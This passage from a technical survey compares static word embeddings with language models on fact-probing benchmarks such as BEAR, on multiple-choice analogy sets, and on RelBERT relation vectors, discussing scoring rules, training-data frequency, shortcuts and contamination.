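| Bandar Seri Begawan | −7.1 | 26% |
| Thimphu | −8.4 | 7% |
| Buenos Aires | −9.8 | 2% |

The sentence with *Kampala* is about 2.5 times (e^0.9) as probable as the next one. The item counts as correct, and it would even if the lead were much smaller.

When the test scores a token with a masked model, it also hides the later tokens of the same word. Otherwise, words split into several tokens would score too well. For example, if the first and last pieces of *souvenir* are visible, the model can predict the middle piece almost with certainty.

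The scoring rule affects the results. When Wiland and colleagues scored only the answer's tokens instead of the whole sentence, accuracy fell significantly. Averaging the token scores instead of adding them up also tended to lower accuracy. Dufter and colleagues scored BERT by averaging over the answer's tokens, so their comparison with fastText may have understated what BERT had learned.

Wiland and colleagues built the items from about a third of KAMEL's relations. For example, they left out people's places of residence, which change over time. They also removed subjects whose names give the answer away and favoured well-known people, places and things. Within each relation, every answer is correct equally often, so a model that always gives the same answer does no better than chance. The standard version has 60 relations and 7,731 items, and the larger version has 78 relations and 40,916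 items.

Fourteen of the relations are one-to-one, meaning each answer fits only one subject, and for these the model chooses among 60 candidates. For the other 46, it chooses among 5 to 25. Chance accuracy is 1.7% for the one-to-one relations, 5.1% for the rest and 4.7% overall. The length of the list strongly affects the score. GPT-2 Large scored 20% on the one-to-one relations with the full lists, but 49% when *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) cut the lists to five candidates.

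Ranking a list of candidate answers also separates lost knowledge from a change in the kind of word a model predicts. Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2024), in *LM-Pub-Quiz*, trained BERT further on scientific abstracts. Afterwards, its top completions of "The native language of Marie Curie is" were *considered*, *discussed* and *presented*. On LAMA's questions, BERT's accuracy fell much further when it chose from its whole vocabulary than when it ranked a list of candidates. Much of the apparent loss of knowledge was therefore a failure to predict the type of answer the sentence called for.

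### Scores by model size

The table gives BEAR scores, in percent, from the original paper and from Kissling and colleagues, who used five templates per relation instead of three.

| Parameters | *BEAR* | Kissling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 billion | GPT-2 13.5, BERT-base 18.4 | ModernBERT-base 16.8 |
| 0.3–0.8 billion | BERT-large 19.9, RoBERTa-large 21.5 | Qwen3.5 21.6, ModernBERT-large 22.0 |
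| 1–2 billion | GPT-2 XL 26.2, OPT 31.5 | Gemma 3 23.6, Llama 3.2 37.6 |
| 2.7–4 billion | OPT 37.3 | Gemma 3 40.5, Llama 3.2 48.7 |
| 6.7–9 billion | OPT 43.8, Llama 2 62.4, Mistral 65.4 | Qwen3.5 51.0, Llama 3.1 62.2 |
| 12–30 billion | OPT-30B 47.9, Llama 2 66.9 | Gemma 3 53.9 |

Larger models score higher within each family, but not always across families: Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters beats OPT with 30 billion. Newer models don't always score higher than older ones. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters scores 53.9%, while the original Gemma with 7 billion scores 62.4% in the same study. The Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 and newer Llama models in that study had been trained further to follow instructions, which may make them worse at ranking plain statements.

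Llama 2, a model from 2023, has the highest score in either study, at 66.9%. Neither study includes the largest current models. BEAR requires the probability of every token in a given sentence, which companies generally don't provide for their closed models.

Training text can matter more than size. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters on the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The models scored between 28% and 34% on BEAR. Even the smaller of their two GPT-2 models, with 209 million parameters, did slightly better than the original GPT-2 XL, which is almost eight times as large but was trained on other web text. Comparing fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia with a language model trained on something else would therefore partly compare their corpora.

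### How static vectors could take the test

The simplest method is the one that Dufter and colleagues used on LAMA, which ignores the relation. To include it, one can average the offsets of some example pairs into a relation vector r, as in the 3CosAvg rule for analogies, and score each candidate c for a subject s by

score(c) = cos(v(s) + r, v(c)).

The larger version of BEAR contains the standard one, so its remaining triples could supply the example pairs without using up test items.

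A relation vector would probably help less than one might expect. If all candidate vectors have length 1, the ranking depends only on

(v(s) + r) · v(c) = v(s) · v(c) + r · v(c).

The last term is the same for every subject, so the relation vector can only raise or lower a candidate for all subjects at once, for example if *Buenos Aires* is close to country names in general. It adds no information specific to Uganda. The vector has more effect on an open vocabulary, where it pushes the ranking towards words of the right type, but BEAR's lists already exclude most words of the wrong type.

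A method that uses the relation differently for each subject needs something like a linear map W, with the score v(c) · W · v(s). W has far more parameters than an offset, so it would need many example pairs or strong constraints on the fit.

Chance would be 4.7% for all three methods, as it is for language models. Because the answers are balanced, this is a more useful baseline than the 22% obtained on LAMA by guessing the most frequent answers. A static embedding score clearly above 4.7% would show that the vectors contain information about individual subjects.

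That score is hard to predict. FastText did slightly better on LAMA once the questions with the most common answers were removed, while BERT did worse, so a balanced test might favour fastText over BERT. Matching Llama 2's 67% looks much harder, because fastText reached only 41% on LAMA, which is an easier test.

### What a correct answer shows

Many correct answers depend on the template's wording. GPT-2 scores 13.5% on BEAR when each template counts separately. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) counted a fact only if the model got it right with all three templates, and GPT-2's score fell to 7.1%. About half of its correct answers were therefore for facts it got wrong with at least one other template.

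A stable answer can still be a guess from the subject's name. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that interpretability researchers often use to study how models recall facts. They judged that 510 of these answers probably rested on clues such as a Swedish-sounding name. In another check, they found 365 facts too obscure for the model to have memorized, though some of these may be among the 510.

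Saynova and colleagues also invented people, about whom there are no facts to recall, and collected cases where a model still predicted the same country or language across several wordings of the prompt. They then damaged and restored individual hidden states to see which ones mattered. The feed-forward blocks in the middle layers were important for facts that the models had probably memorized, as in the usual account of recall. Late layers at the last token position were critical for guesses and name-based answers. Researchers who mix these cases may therefore describe a mechanism that no single kind of answer uses.

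### Facts that occur often, and facts that never occur

The frequency of a fact in the training text has a large effect on recall. Christoph and colleagues counted the Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of each BEAR fact. When there were at least 1,024, their models were right 79–89% of the time, compared with 26–33% for rarer facts. They summarized the relationship as

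p(correct) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α,

where x is the number of sentences and α measures how efficiently a model learns. With their values of α, a fact with 100 such sentences has a 40% chance of a correct answer in the least efficient model and a 49% chance in the most efficient one. Differences in frequency between two training corpora could thus easily pass for differences between two kinds of model.

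The form of the mention matters too. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model was more accurate when the two entities occurred together under their explicit names.

With x = 0, the formula still gives 12%, well above chance. Some of these facts may occur in sentences that the search missed, but experiments that remove sentences from the training text suggest that models can also work without such sentences.

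Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, repeated short stretches of the training of OLMo 2, a model family with public training data. They chose facts that the model had learned during a given stretch and replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both the subject and the object of such a fact. Accuracy on these facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above the majority baseline. When they replaced every document that mentioned either one, the model no longer learned the facts. But this second change affected 17–44% of all documents, compared with at most 5% for the first. The model had also seen documents with both names earlier in training, which could explain part of the accuracy that remained after the first change.

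Sindlinger and colleagues avoided the problem of earlier documents by training from scratch. They trained a GPT-2 model on Wikipedia and identified the BEAR facts it had learned. They then removed sentences that mentioned both entities of such a fact, as well as sentences that mentioned only one, unless that entity was very common, and trained a second model on the rest. On 3,221 facts that Wikipedia mentions often enough for a model to learn, accuracy fell only from 20.5% for the first model to 17.3% for the second.

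This small drop is the net result of larger changes. The first model had learned about 660 of the facts, and the second failed on 261 of them, or roughly 40%. It made up for many of these losses with new correct answers. For instance, it could choose *Prague* for the Czech Republic once *Warsaw* was no longer a competing answer. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the changes may be due to chance, and their search may have missed unusual forms of names.

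Even so, about 400 facts survived without any matched sentence that mentions both entities. Among the ten training sentences estimated to have most influenced each correct answer that depended on the removed text, 66% mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. Sentences with one entity are far more common, which partly explains this difference.

Static vectors behave similarly, since analogies between them still hold after direct co-occurrences are removed. A city's name appears near local surnames, foods and politicians, which can indicate its country even if no sentence names both the city and the country. A correct answer on BEAR may therefore come from the kind of indirect evidence that static vectors also summarize.

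### Shortcuts taken despite knowing the fact

A language model can also hold the relevant facts but give an answer that contradicts them. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare pairs of things, such as which of two rivers is longer. They also asked separately for the numbers, such as each river's length. The models' own numbers usually implied a better answer than their direct comparisons.

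Lehmann and colleagues then tested three possible shortcuts: the order of the two names, the popularity of each entity, and its association with words such as *longest*. To measure the association, they averaged the static word vectors of five adjectives for high values into h and of five for low values into l, then scored each entity e by cos(e, h − l). The vectors came from Numberbatch, which combines text with the ConceptNet database, so they don't measure co-occurrence alone.

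Popular entities are often also large, so it is hard to tell whether a model knows the answer or is using popularity as a shortcut. Lehmann and colleagues therefore selected questions in which each clue pointed to the right answer half the time, independently of the other clues. The figures below show how many times as likely a correct answer was when the clue pointed to it.

| Clue | Effect on the chance of a correct answer |
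|---|---|
| Order of the names | up to almost 2 times |
| Popularity | about 1.1–1.25 times |
| Association in static vectors | about 1.05–1.15 times |
| The model's own numbers | around 1.5 times in the largest models |

For the smallest models, a simple classifier based on the three shortcuts predicted the answers better than the models' own numbers did. The models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their numbers, especially when these were accurate. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 points when the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but some answers still contradicted the numbers.

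Word association has only a small effect on how these models compare things. It may matter more for questions about a single fact, where GPT-J's wrong answers often had a higher co-occurrence count than the correct ones.

### Open-answer tests

Static vectors can't be evaluated on tests that require a model to generate facts as free-form text. The nearest neighbours of *Marie Curie* may include *Warsaw* and *radium*, but the list doesn't show how either is connected to her.

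In such a setting, *Beyond Questions* (2026) measures recall (the share of the reference facts that a model produces) and precision (the share of the model's statements that are correct). One experiment covers 600 entities in three groups of 200, ranked by how many statements Wikidata holds about them.

| Model | Recall, least to most popular | Precision, least to most popular |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24%, 29%, 39% | 76%, 75%, 79% |
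| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26%, 28%, 36% | 51%, 51%, 63% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8%, 6%, 8% | 51%, 53%, 54% |

These figures date from May 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. GPT-5.4 recalls fewer facts about obscure entities than about popular ones, but the facts it does state are almost as reliable. DeepSeek V3.2 has similar recall but makes more mistakes, particularly about less popular entities. A test like BEAR would not show this difference, because it makes every model choose an answer to every question.

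## Answering analogy questions

A multiple-choice analogy question gives one pair of words as an example and asks which of several other pairs has the same relation. It suits both kinds of model because it neither states the relation in words nor requires a written answer. *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (Ushio et al., 2021) compared three language models with three static embeddings on such questions. RoBERTa, the best of the language models, only tied with fastText until its scoring was tuned on sample questions.

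### Five sets of questions

In one question from the SAT, a US college admission test, students choose which of five pairs is most like *word* and *language*: *paint* and *portrait*, *poetry* and *rhythm*, *note* and *music*, *tale* and *story*, or *week* and *year*. The answer is *note* and *music*. *Week* and *year* come close because they are also a part and a whole, so recognizing that relation is not enough to answer the question.

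| Set | Source | Options | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | mostly real SAT questions | 5 | 337 |
| U2 | school exercises for ages 9 and up | 3–5 | 228 |
| U4 | exercises from beginner to graduate-admission level | 3–5 | 432 |
| Google | the word2vec analogy set, recast | 4 | 500 |
| BATS | the BATS analogy set, recast | 4 | 1,799 |

Turney and colleagues compiled the SAT set in 2003, and U2 and U4 come from two units of an educational website. Ushio and colleagues kept a further 10% of each set for tuning.

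To recast the Google and BATS questions as multiple choice, Ushio and colleagues added three wrong options to each correct pair. If the example is (Paris, France) and the correct answer is (Tokyo, Japan), the wrong options might be:

- two words from the first column of the relation, such as (Rome, Oslo)
- two words from the second column, such as (Germany, Canada)
- a pair from another relation in the same broad group, such as (Argentina, peso)

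None of these wrong options pairs a city with the wrong country, such as (Tokyo, Italy). Anyone who recognizes that the first word should be a capital and the second a country can therefore answer without knowing any country's capital. The wrong options in the SAT and school questions are harder to rule out because the question writers meant them to mislead people.

### How each model scores an option

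For the static vectors, Ushio and colleagues chose the option whose offset had the highest cosine similarity to that of the example pair.

For the language models, they put the example and an option into a template, which produces sentences such as "word is to language as note is to music". They then computed the sentence's perplexity,

exp( −(1/m) · Σ log p(token | context) ),

where m is the number of tokens and the context is the same as in BEAR's scores for causal and masked models. A lower perplexity means a more probable sentence, so the simplest method picks the option with the lowest perplexity.

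Perplexity also depends on how likely the individual words are. An option such as *week* and *year* could win because both words are common, whatever their relation. The most successful variant corrects for this:

score = log S − a · log P(first word) − b · log P(second word).

Here S measures how well the whole sentence fits, compared with the sentences for the other options. Each P estimates how likely one word of the option is after the example pair, regardless of the option's other word. Positive values of a and b penalize words that are likely anyway. Ushio and colleagues also tried negative values, which favour such words.

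They also used the fact that an analogy still holds when its words are reordered in certain ways. If *word* is to *language* as *note* is to *music*, then *note* is to *music* as *word* is to *language*, and *word* is to *note* as *language* is to *music*. Eight of the 24 possible orders preserve the analogy. The final score combines the scores of these valid orders and subtracts a multiple of the combined score of the 16 invalid ones.

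This method requires choosing the template, a and b, the weight of the invalid orders, and how to combine the orders. The grid of settings has more than 150,000 combinations. For each model and each set, Ushio and colleagues used the combination that did best on the tuning questions, of which U2 has only 24. They tuned nothing for the static vectors, although reordering the words would work for offsets too.

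### The effect of tuning

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The untuned models use plain perplexity and one fixed template, and the tuned ones use the corrected score.

| Model | SAT | U2 | U4 | Google | BATS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.0 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 23.6 |
| word2vec | 41.8 | 40.4 | 39.6 | 93.2 | 63.8 | 55.8 |
| GloVe | 47.8 | 46.5 | 39.8 | 96.0 | 68.7 | 59.8 |
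| fastText | 47.8 | 43.0 | 40.7 | 96.6 | 72.0 | 60.0 |
| BERT, untuned | 32.9 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 80.8 | 61.5 | 48.4 |
| BERT, tuned | 41.8 | 44.7 | 41.2 | 88.8 | 67.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-2, untuned | 35.9 | 41.2 | 44.9 | 80.4 | 63.5 | 53.2 |
| GPT-2, tuned | 56.7 | 50.9 | 49.5 | 95.2 | 81.2 | 66.7 |
| RoBERTa, untuned | 42.4 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 90.8 | 69.7 | 60.2 |
| RoBERTa, tuned | 53.4 | 58.3 | 57.4 | 93.6 | 78.4 | 68.2 |

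Without tuning, RoBERTa and fastText have almost the same average. RoBERTa does better on the two school sets, and fastText on the other three. BERT and GPT-2 have much lower averages. Tuning adds 8 to 14 points to each language model's average, and almost 21 points to GPT-2's score on the SAT.

The tuned scores are valid, since the settings were chosen without using the test questions. They show how well a language model can do when labelled questions of the same kind are available for tuning. The static vectors were not tuned this way, so the 8-point gap between tuned RoBERTa and fastText compares a model with supervision to one without. The best values of a, b and the weight of the invalid orders also varied from set to set, so a user with a new kind of question would not know which to choose. Tuning did not always help, either. With another scoring formula, tuning on the 24 questions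 from U2 lowered GPT-2's accuracy on that set from 44.7% to 37.7%.

The choice of scoring rule matters even more than tuning. Ushio and colleagues also applied offset similarity, the rule used for static embeddings, to the hidden states of the two words in BERT's last layer. BERT then scored between 22% and 28% on every set, which is close to guessing. A comparison that used only this rule would have made BERT appear to hold almost no relational knowledge.

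### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some of the questions are easy to guess without the example pair. Ushio and colleagues showed this with a baseline that picks the option whose two words have the highest PMI, or strongest tendency to co-occur, in Wikipedia. It scored 57% on Google and 43% on BATS, where random guessing gives 25%. On U4 it scored 39.1%, about the same as word2vec and less than two points below fastText, so the static embeddings' scores on U4 are weak evidence that their offsets capture relations. The baseline does poorly on the SAT questions, where it scored 23%.

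In a second check, Ushio and colleagues hid one word of every option. BERT still answered 72% of the Google questions correctly without the first word and 64% without the second. On BATS it scored 62% and 63%, only about 5 points less than with both words visible. The recast format partly explains this. If the example is (Paris, France), hiding the first words leaves *Japan*, *Oslo*, *Canada* and *peso*. Only two of these are countries, so a model that recognized only the type of word would get about half the questions right. Ushio and colleagues conclude that the words in the correct pair tend to resemble those in the example more than the words in the wrong options do.

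Other questions have more than one defensible answer. For *beautiful* and *pretty*, RoBERTa chose *brave* and *valiant*, but the answer key gives *terrible* and *bad*. But some of its answers to the easiest U2 questions are clearly wrong. Given *wrench* and *tool*, it chose *tree* and *forest* over *carrot* and *vegetable*.

### A method from 2005

On the complete SAT set of 374 questions, Peter Turney's Latent Relational Analysis (LRA) did better than any static embedding. LRA is a much older method that represents pairs of words instead of single words.

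1. Build a table with a row for every word pair and a column for every pattern that can link two words in a text, such as "X is the capital of Y".
2. Count how often each pair occurs with each pattern, including occurrences in which a synonym replaces one of the words.
3. Weight the counts by a measure based on PMI, then compress each row into a short vector.
4. Choose the option whose vector has the highest cosine with the vector of the example pair.

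LRA answered 56.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 49.7% for fastText. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, scored 53.7% without solved examples and 65.2% with a few. GPT-2 reached 57.8%, but only when Ushio and colleagues tuned it on the test questions.

LRA's result suggests that offsets between word vectors miss relational information present in ordinary text. A static embedding summarizes all the contexts of *note* in one vector and all those of *music* in another. LRA separately records the contexts in which the two words occur together, which are the most likely to show how they are related. However, it needs such contexts for every pair, or at least for a pair formed by substituting synonyms.

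### Direction, type and the right partner

The wrong options in the recast questions have the wrong types, so a good score could reflect knowledge of types alone. Rezaee and Camacho-Collados (2022) tested this separately in *Probing Relational Knowledge in Language Models via Word Analogies*. They used the 40 relations in BATS and paired each correct answer with one wrong answer, so guessing would be right half the time. The wrong answer had the wrong partner, the wrong direction or the wrong types.

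RoBERTa and fastText were scored in two ways. The first involved no training. RoBERTa's answer was the sentence with the lower perplexity, and fastText's was the more similar offset. The second method trained a small neural network on each model's vectors to tell true analogies from false ones.

| Wrong answer, with an example | fastText, untrained | RoBERTa-large, untrained | fastText, trained | RoBERTa-large, trained |
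|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong partner (Rome, France) | 65.7 | 86.5 | 69.3 | 78.6 |
| Wrong direction (Italy, Rome) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 97.1 | 96.1 |
| Wrong types (Rome, Oslo) | 77.5 | 74.4 | 90.3 | 91.5 |

RoBERTa and fastText are about equally good at identifying a relation's direction and type. RoBERTa is better at finding the right partner for a word, such as matching Rome as a capital with Italy rather than France. Without training, its lead on this task is 17 points for encyclopedic relations and 26 points for lexical ones, where fastText scores 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

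Part of this lead may come from how the questions are constructed. According to the paper's notation, the wrong pair reuses a word from the example. If so, the offsets from Paris to France and from Rome to France both contain the vector for *France*, which makes them more similar and draws fastText towards the wrong answer. With training, the lead on encyclopedic relations nearly disappears, and RoBERTa scores 62.5% to fastText's 62.0%.

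Some of the pairs counted as wrong are actually true. If the relation links things to their colours, replacing *blood* with *tomato* in (blood, red) gives another true pair. Trained RoBERTa scored close to 50% on such relations, so the averages understate both models' relational knowledge. It scored 78% on countries and capitals, where replacing one word always makes the pair false.

### RelBERT

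Subtracting one static word vector from another gives an offset, but a language model has no obvious equivalent. *RelBERT* fine-tunes RoBERTa to turn any pair of words into a relation vector. It first puts the pair into a fixed sentence. For Paris and France, the sentence begins "Today, I finally discovered the relation between Paris and France" and continues to a blank. The relation vector is the average of the last layer's hidden states, excluding the blank.

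The training pairs come from a collection of human judgements on 79 relations, such as an object and its typical part. For each relation, Ushio and colleagues took the ten pairs that people considered most typical and used 80% of them, or about 630 pairs in all. Let x be the vector of one pair, p the vector of another pair with the same relation, and n the vectors of pairs that don't have it. Training lowers

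−log [ exp(cos(x, p)/τ) / ( exp(cos(x, p)/τ) + Σ exp(cos(x, n)/τ) ) ],

which is small when x is much closer to p than to any n. The constant τ, here 0.5, controls how strongly the differences count. To answer an analogy question, RelBERT chooses the option whose relation vector has the highest cosine with that of the example, just as fastText does with offsets.

The table compares the larger RelBERT (354 million parameters) with fastText and two language models that use plain perplexity. Flan-UL2 (20 billion parameters) had the highest average of the more than 30 language models compared.

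| Set | Guessing | fastText | RoBERTa-large | Flan-UL2 | RelBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 20.0 | 47.1 | 40.6 | 50.0 | 73.3 |
| U2 | 23.6 | 38.2 | 50.4 | 53.1 | 67.5 |
| U4 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 49.8 | 57.2 | 63.0 |
| BATS | 25.0 | 70.7 | 69.9 | 74.9 | 80.9 |
| Google | 25.0 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 91.8 | 95.2 |
| SCAN (science and metaphors) | 2.5 | 21.7 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 27.2 |
| NELL (names) | 14.3 | 59.8 | 38.2 | 53.8 | 65.8 |
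| T-REX (names) | 2.1 | 23.0 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 64.5 |
| ConceptNet (common sense) | 5.9 | 15.2 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 47.5 |
| Average | 15.8 | 45.1 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 65.0 |

RelBERT has the highest score on every set. Without fine-tuning, none of the language models beats fastText on Google, SCAN or NELL, and RoBERTa's average is slightly lower than fastText's.

FastText trails RelBERT mainly on lexical relations. An earlier version of *RelBERT* splits the BATS results by family of relations. On lexical relations, fastText scores 34.0% and RelBERT 72.4%. Their scores are much closer on encyclopedic relations (71.6% and 71.3%) and morphological ones (88.5% and 90.0%).

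The wrong options again limit what these scores show. On NELL, T-REX and ConceptNet, the wrong options are true pairs from other relations, plus the correct pair in reverse. RelBERT therefore has to recognize that a pair links, say, a coach to a team, but never has to reject a coach who works for a different team. Rezaee and Camacho-Collados's test does require this, and without further training RelBERT scored 79.8% on it, compared with 86.5% for the plain RoBERTa-large.

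RelBERT leads fastText by 20 points on analogy questions, but its average lead over the best word vectors on the five relation classification datasets is only 3 points (86.3 compared with 83.1). Three of those classification datasets leave little room for improvement, which explains some of the difference, but supervision probably matters too. In classification, both kinds of vector are fed to a trained classifier, while on the analogy questions only RelBERT has been trained on relations.

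### Does fine-tuning draw out knowledge or add it?

In their first paper on RelBERT, Ushio and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning makes it harder to tell how much the original model knew, so they tested RelBERT on relations that its training pairs do not cover. The training set is about 630 pairs of common words, with no names of people or places and no word forms, so RelBERT can't have learned from it who belonged to which political party, for example. RelBERT still answered 64.5% of the T-REX questions and 90% of the morphological questions in BATS correctly.

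*RelBERT* extends the earlier test, which left hypernym pairs out of training, to five relations, removing each in turn from the smaller model's training. The damage was again limited, with the largest loss on antonyms in CogALex-V, where F1 fell from 68.2 to 60.5. F1 on part-whole pairs in the same dataset rose from 64.5 to 70.3. This is weaker evidence than the results on names, because the classifier on top of RelBERT still trained on labelled examples of the removed relation.

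When fine-tuned on the same pairs, the smaller BERT averaged 45.0% on the nine analogy sets, almost exactly fastText's score, while the smaller RoBERTa averaged 59.0%. If the pairs themselves supplied the knowledge, the two models should have scored closer together. RoBERTa was pre-trained on more text, and more varied text, which is the explanation Ushio and colleagues favour, though RoBERTa may also be easier to fine-tune. The exact scores depend partly on the random starting point of training. In three runs that differed only in that starting point, the smaller RelBERT averaged 59.0%, 53.8% and 53.6%, and its T-REX score ranged from 46% to 67%. This variation alone is too small to explain the 14-point gap between BERT and RoBERTa.

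Fine-tuning teaches the model which pairs to treat as alike. When Ushio and colleagues trained the smaller model on pairs of names from T-REX instead, its score on T-REX questions rose from 66.7% to 83.6%, but its SAT score fell from 59.9% to 46.8%. The wording of the template hardly matters after fine-tuning. Replacing "the relation" with "Napoleon Bonaparte" lowered the average score by less than 3 points.

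On balance, the facts seem to come from pre-training, and fine-tuning makes them detectable by cosine similarity. However, the experiments don't give static vectors the same treatment. A small network trained on the same 630 pairs could adjust fastText's offsets similarly, and without that control we can't tell how much of RelBERT's lead reflects extra knowledge.

Petersen and van der Plas (2023), in *Can Language Models Learn Analogical Reasoning?*, give a rough idea of how much supervision can help. They used offset similarity with fastText, BERT and a version of BERT that they fine-tuned on 4,930 true and false analogies. They tested all three on questions that psychologists had written for a study of college students. One question is whether *tarantula* is to *spider* as *bee* is to *insect* or to *hive*.

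| Solver | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT, without fine-tuning | 53% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 69% |
| fastText | 70% |
| College students | about 84% |

Before fine-tuning, BERT's offsets scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and afterwards they did as well as fastText's. FastText did better when the two pairs were close in meaning (82% against 75%), and the fine-tuned BERT did slightly better when they were far apart (62% against 58%). The test is small, so these last two differences may be due to chance.

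### Larger models and open answers

Larger language models can answer analogy questions presented as an ordinary multiple-choice test. In *RelBERT*, GPT-4 scored 62.5% on the SAT when asked which numbered statement is an analogy, and 79.6% when asked which statement about the two relations is correct. The wording therefore determined whether GPT-4 did worse or better than the RelBERT model, which scored 73.3%. Four smaller models scored 9 to 22 points lower with a numbered list than when the researchers compared the perplexity of separate sentences.

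In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, to complete 846 analogies without giving them answer options. Other researchers had given the same analogies to people in 2020. Each model answered every question 40 times. Volunteers then rated how similar the relation in the second pair was to the relation in the first, on a scale from 1 to 7.

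Five of the six models received higher average ratings for their answers than people did, but by no more than 0.18 points. This was mostly because people gave a greater variety of weak answers. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers, no model did better than people, and two did slightly worse. Stronger models have appeared since, but there may be little room to improve on such short questions.

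The study also ranked 2.2 million GloVe entries by the 3CosAdd rule. The top-ranked word matched the language models' answers 6.3% of the time and people's answers 4.8%. One of the top ten words matched in 27% and 22% of cases, respectively. These figures probably understate what GloVe can do, because the ranking appears to include the three words in the question, which usually come out near the top. They also measure agreement rather than quality, since the volunteers did not rate GloVe's answers.

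People tended to rate answers higher when the two offsets were more parallel in GloVe, with a standardized regression coefficient of 0.19. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with hidden states from the four open models, the coefficient was 0.09 for Gemma and about 0.04 or less for the others. The models therefore produce good analogies without visibly parallel offsets in their hidden states. This agrees with BERT's poor results under the offset rule and is another reason not to judge a language model's knowledge by that rule.

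Liu and colleagues also ran a control close to the one missing from RelBERT's evaluation. They learned a single transformation of all the GloVe vectors from 4,422 related word pairs, excluding any pair that appeared in the test answers. GloVe's first choice then matched the language models' answers 13.0% of the time, twice as often as without the transformation, and one of its first ten choices matched 38% of the time. Static vectors evidently hold relational information that plain offsets do not capture. How far such training would close the gap to RelBERT on multiple-choice questions remains untested.

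### Were the questions in the training text?

Some of these scores could come from memorized questions. The Google and BATS questions are free to download, and U2 and U4 come from a public website. Researchers have to request the SAT set from its author, but its questions come from old exams and may well be available elsewhere. Leaked questions would help language models more than static embeddings, because a large language model can memorize a passage, while one more web page hardly changes the co-occurrence counts that determine a word's vector.

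Leaked test questions probably made little difference to the early results. The largest GPT-2 answered only 37% of the SAT questions correctly without tuning, and a model that had memorized the answers would probably have scored higher. GPT-4's 79.6% is harder to interpret because OpenAI has not published the model's training text.

Liu and colleagues argue that their models were probably not just copying. No person had given about 59% of the models' distinct answers to the same question, such as *innocence* for "*beggar* is to *poverty* as *child* is to what?" People rated some of these above the best human answer. But this percentage gives rare and common answers equal weight, and each model gave its most frequent answer 85% of the time. Some of those frequent answers could still be memorized.

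The psychologists' questions in Petersen and van der Plas's test appeared in 2022, four years after BERT, so BERT is unlikely to have seen them. None of these studies tested the recent models on questions written after their training ended.

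## Word vectors taken out of language models

Some researchers compare the two kinds of model by turning the language model into a static embedding, with one fixed vector per word. They then test these vectors on the same questions as GloVe's, with the same scoring rules. But they have to choose which of the language model's many vectors for a word to use. Mahajan and colleagues made this comparison on BATS with 13 models. With 3CosAdd, GloVe answered 35% of the questions correctly and Llama 3 answered 5%. Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of vectors.

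### Four ways to get one vector per word

| Source | Procedure | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | Look the word up in the table at layer 0 | Everything the later layers add |
| Bare word | Run the model on the word alone and read a hidden state | Any help from context |
| Average | Run the model on many sentences containing the word and average its hidden states | Differences between senses |
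| Embedding model | Use a model trained further to turn text into vectors | The original model's own vectors |

The input embedding is the closest counterpart to a GloVe vector. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) likens it to the fixed meaning a word has before context modifies it. Input embeddings work poorly for words that are split into several tokens. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) gives the example of *corkscrew*, which Llama 3.1 splits into *c*, *orks* and *crew*. The study represents each word by its last token, so at layer 0 *corkscrew* has the same vector as any other word that ends in the token *crew*.

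Running the model on the bare word lets the layers combine such pieces. But Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, call a bare word an "unnatural input", because the word probably never appeared alone in the training data. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, trained linear probes on ten models to predict 58 properties of words, such as how concrete a word is or how early children learn it. Putting the word into a sentence, rather than running it alone, improved the predictions for every property, and averaging over 50 sentences worked better than using the single question "What is the meaning of the word ...?" These are properties of single words, so the result doesn't carry over directly to relations.

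Averaging a word's hidden states over sentences blends the animal *mouse* with the computer *mouse*, as GloVe does. It also discards most of what the model computes. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that in every layer of BERT and GPT-2, one fixed vector explains on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's hidden states. Causal models have a further disadvantage because they compute each hidden state without the words that follow. In "the bank of the river", the hidden state at *bank* contains nothing about the river.

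Embedding models usually get further training with a contrastive loss like RelBERT's, which draws the vectors of related texts together and pushes others apart, and this can change word vectors considerably. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) first let two Llama models attend to text on both sides of a word, then trained them contrastively. On a test of verb meaning, such as whether an action has a natural endpoint, the first step alone made the vectors worse, but after contrastive training the larger Llama did better than both original BERTs. An embedding model's score therefore reflects this extra training as well as what the language model had already learned.

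### Why the last layer is a poor place to look

A causal model turns its last hidden state into probabilities for the next token with a formula like word2vec's, using an output vector for each token. Training therefore shapes this state to predict what comes next, which may have little to do with the meaning of the current word. For example, a comma or the word *is* is likely to follow the bare word *Japan*, but either could also follow thousands of other nouns. The hidden state may still contain information about Japan, but that information need not determine which vectors are close to each other.

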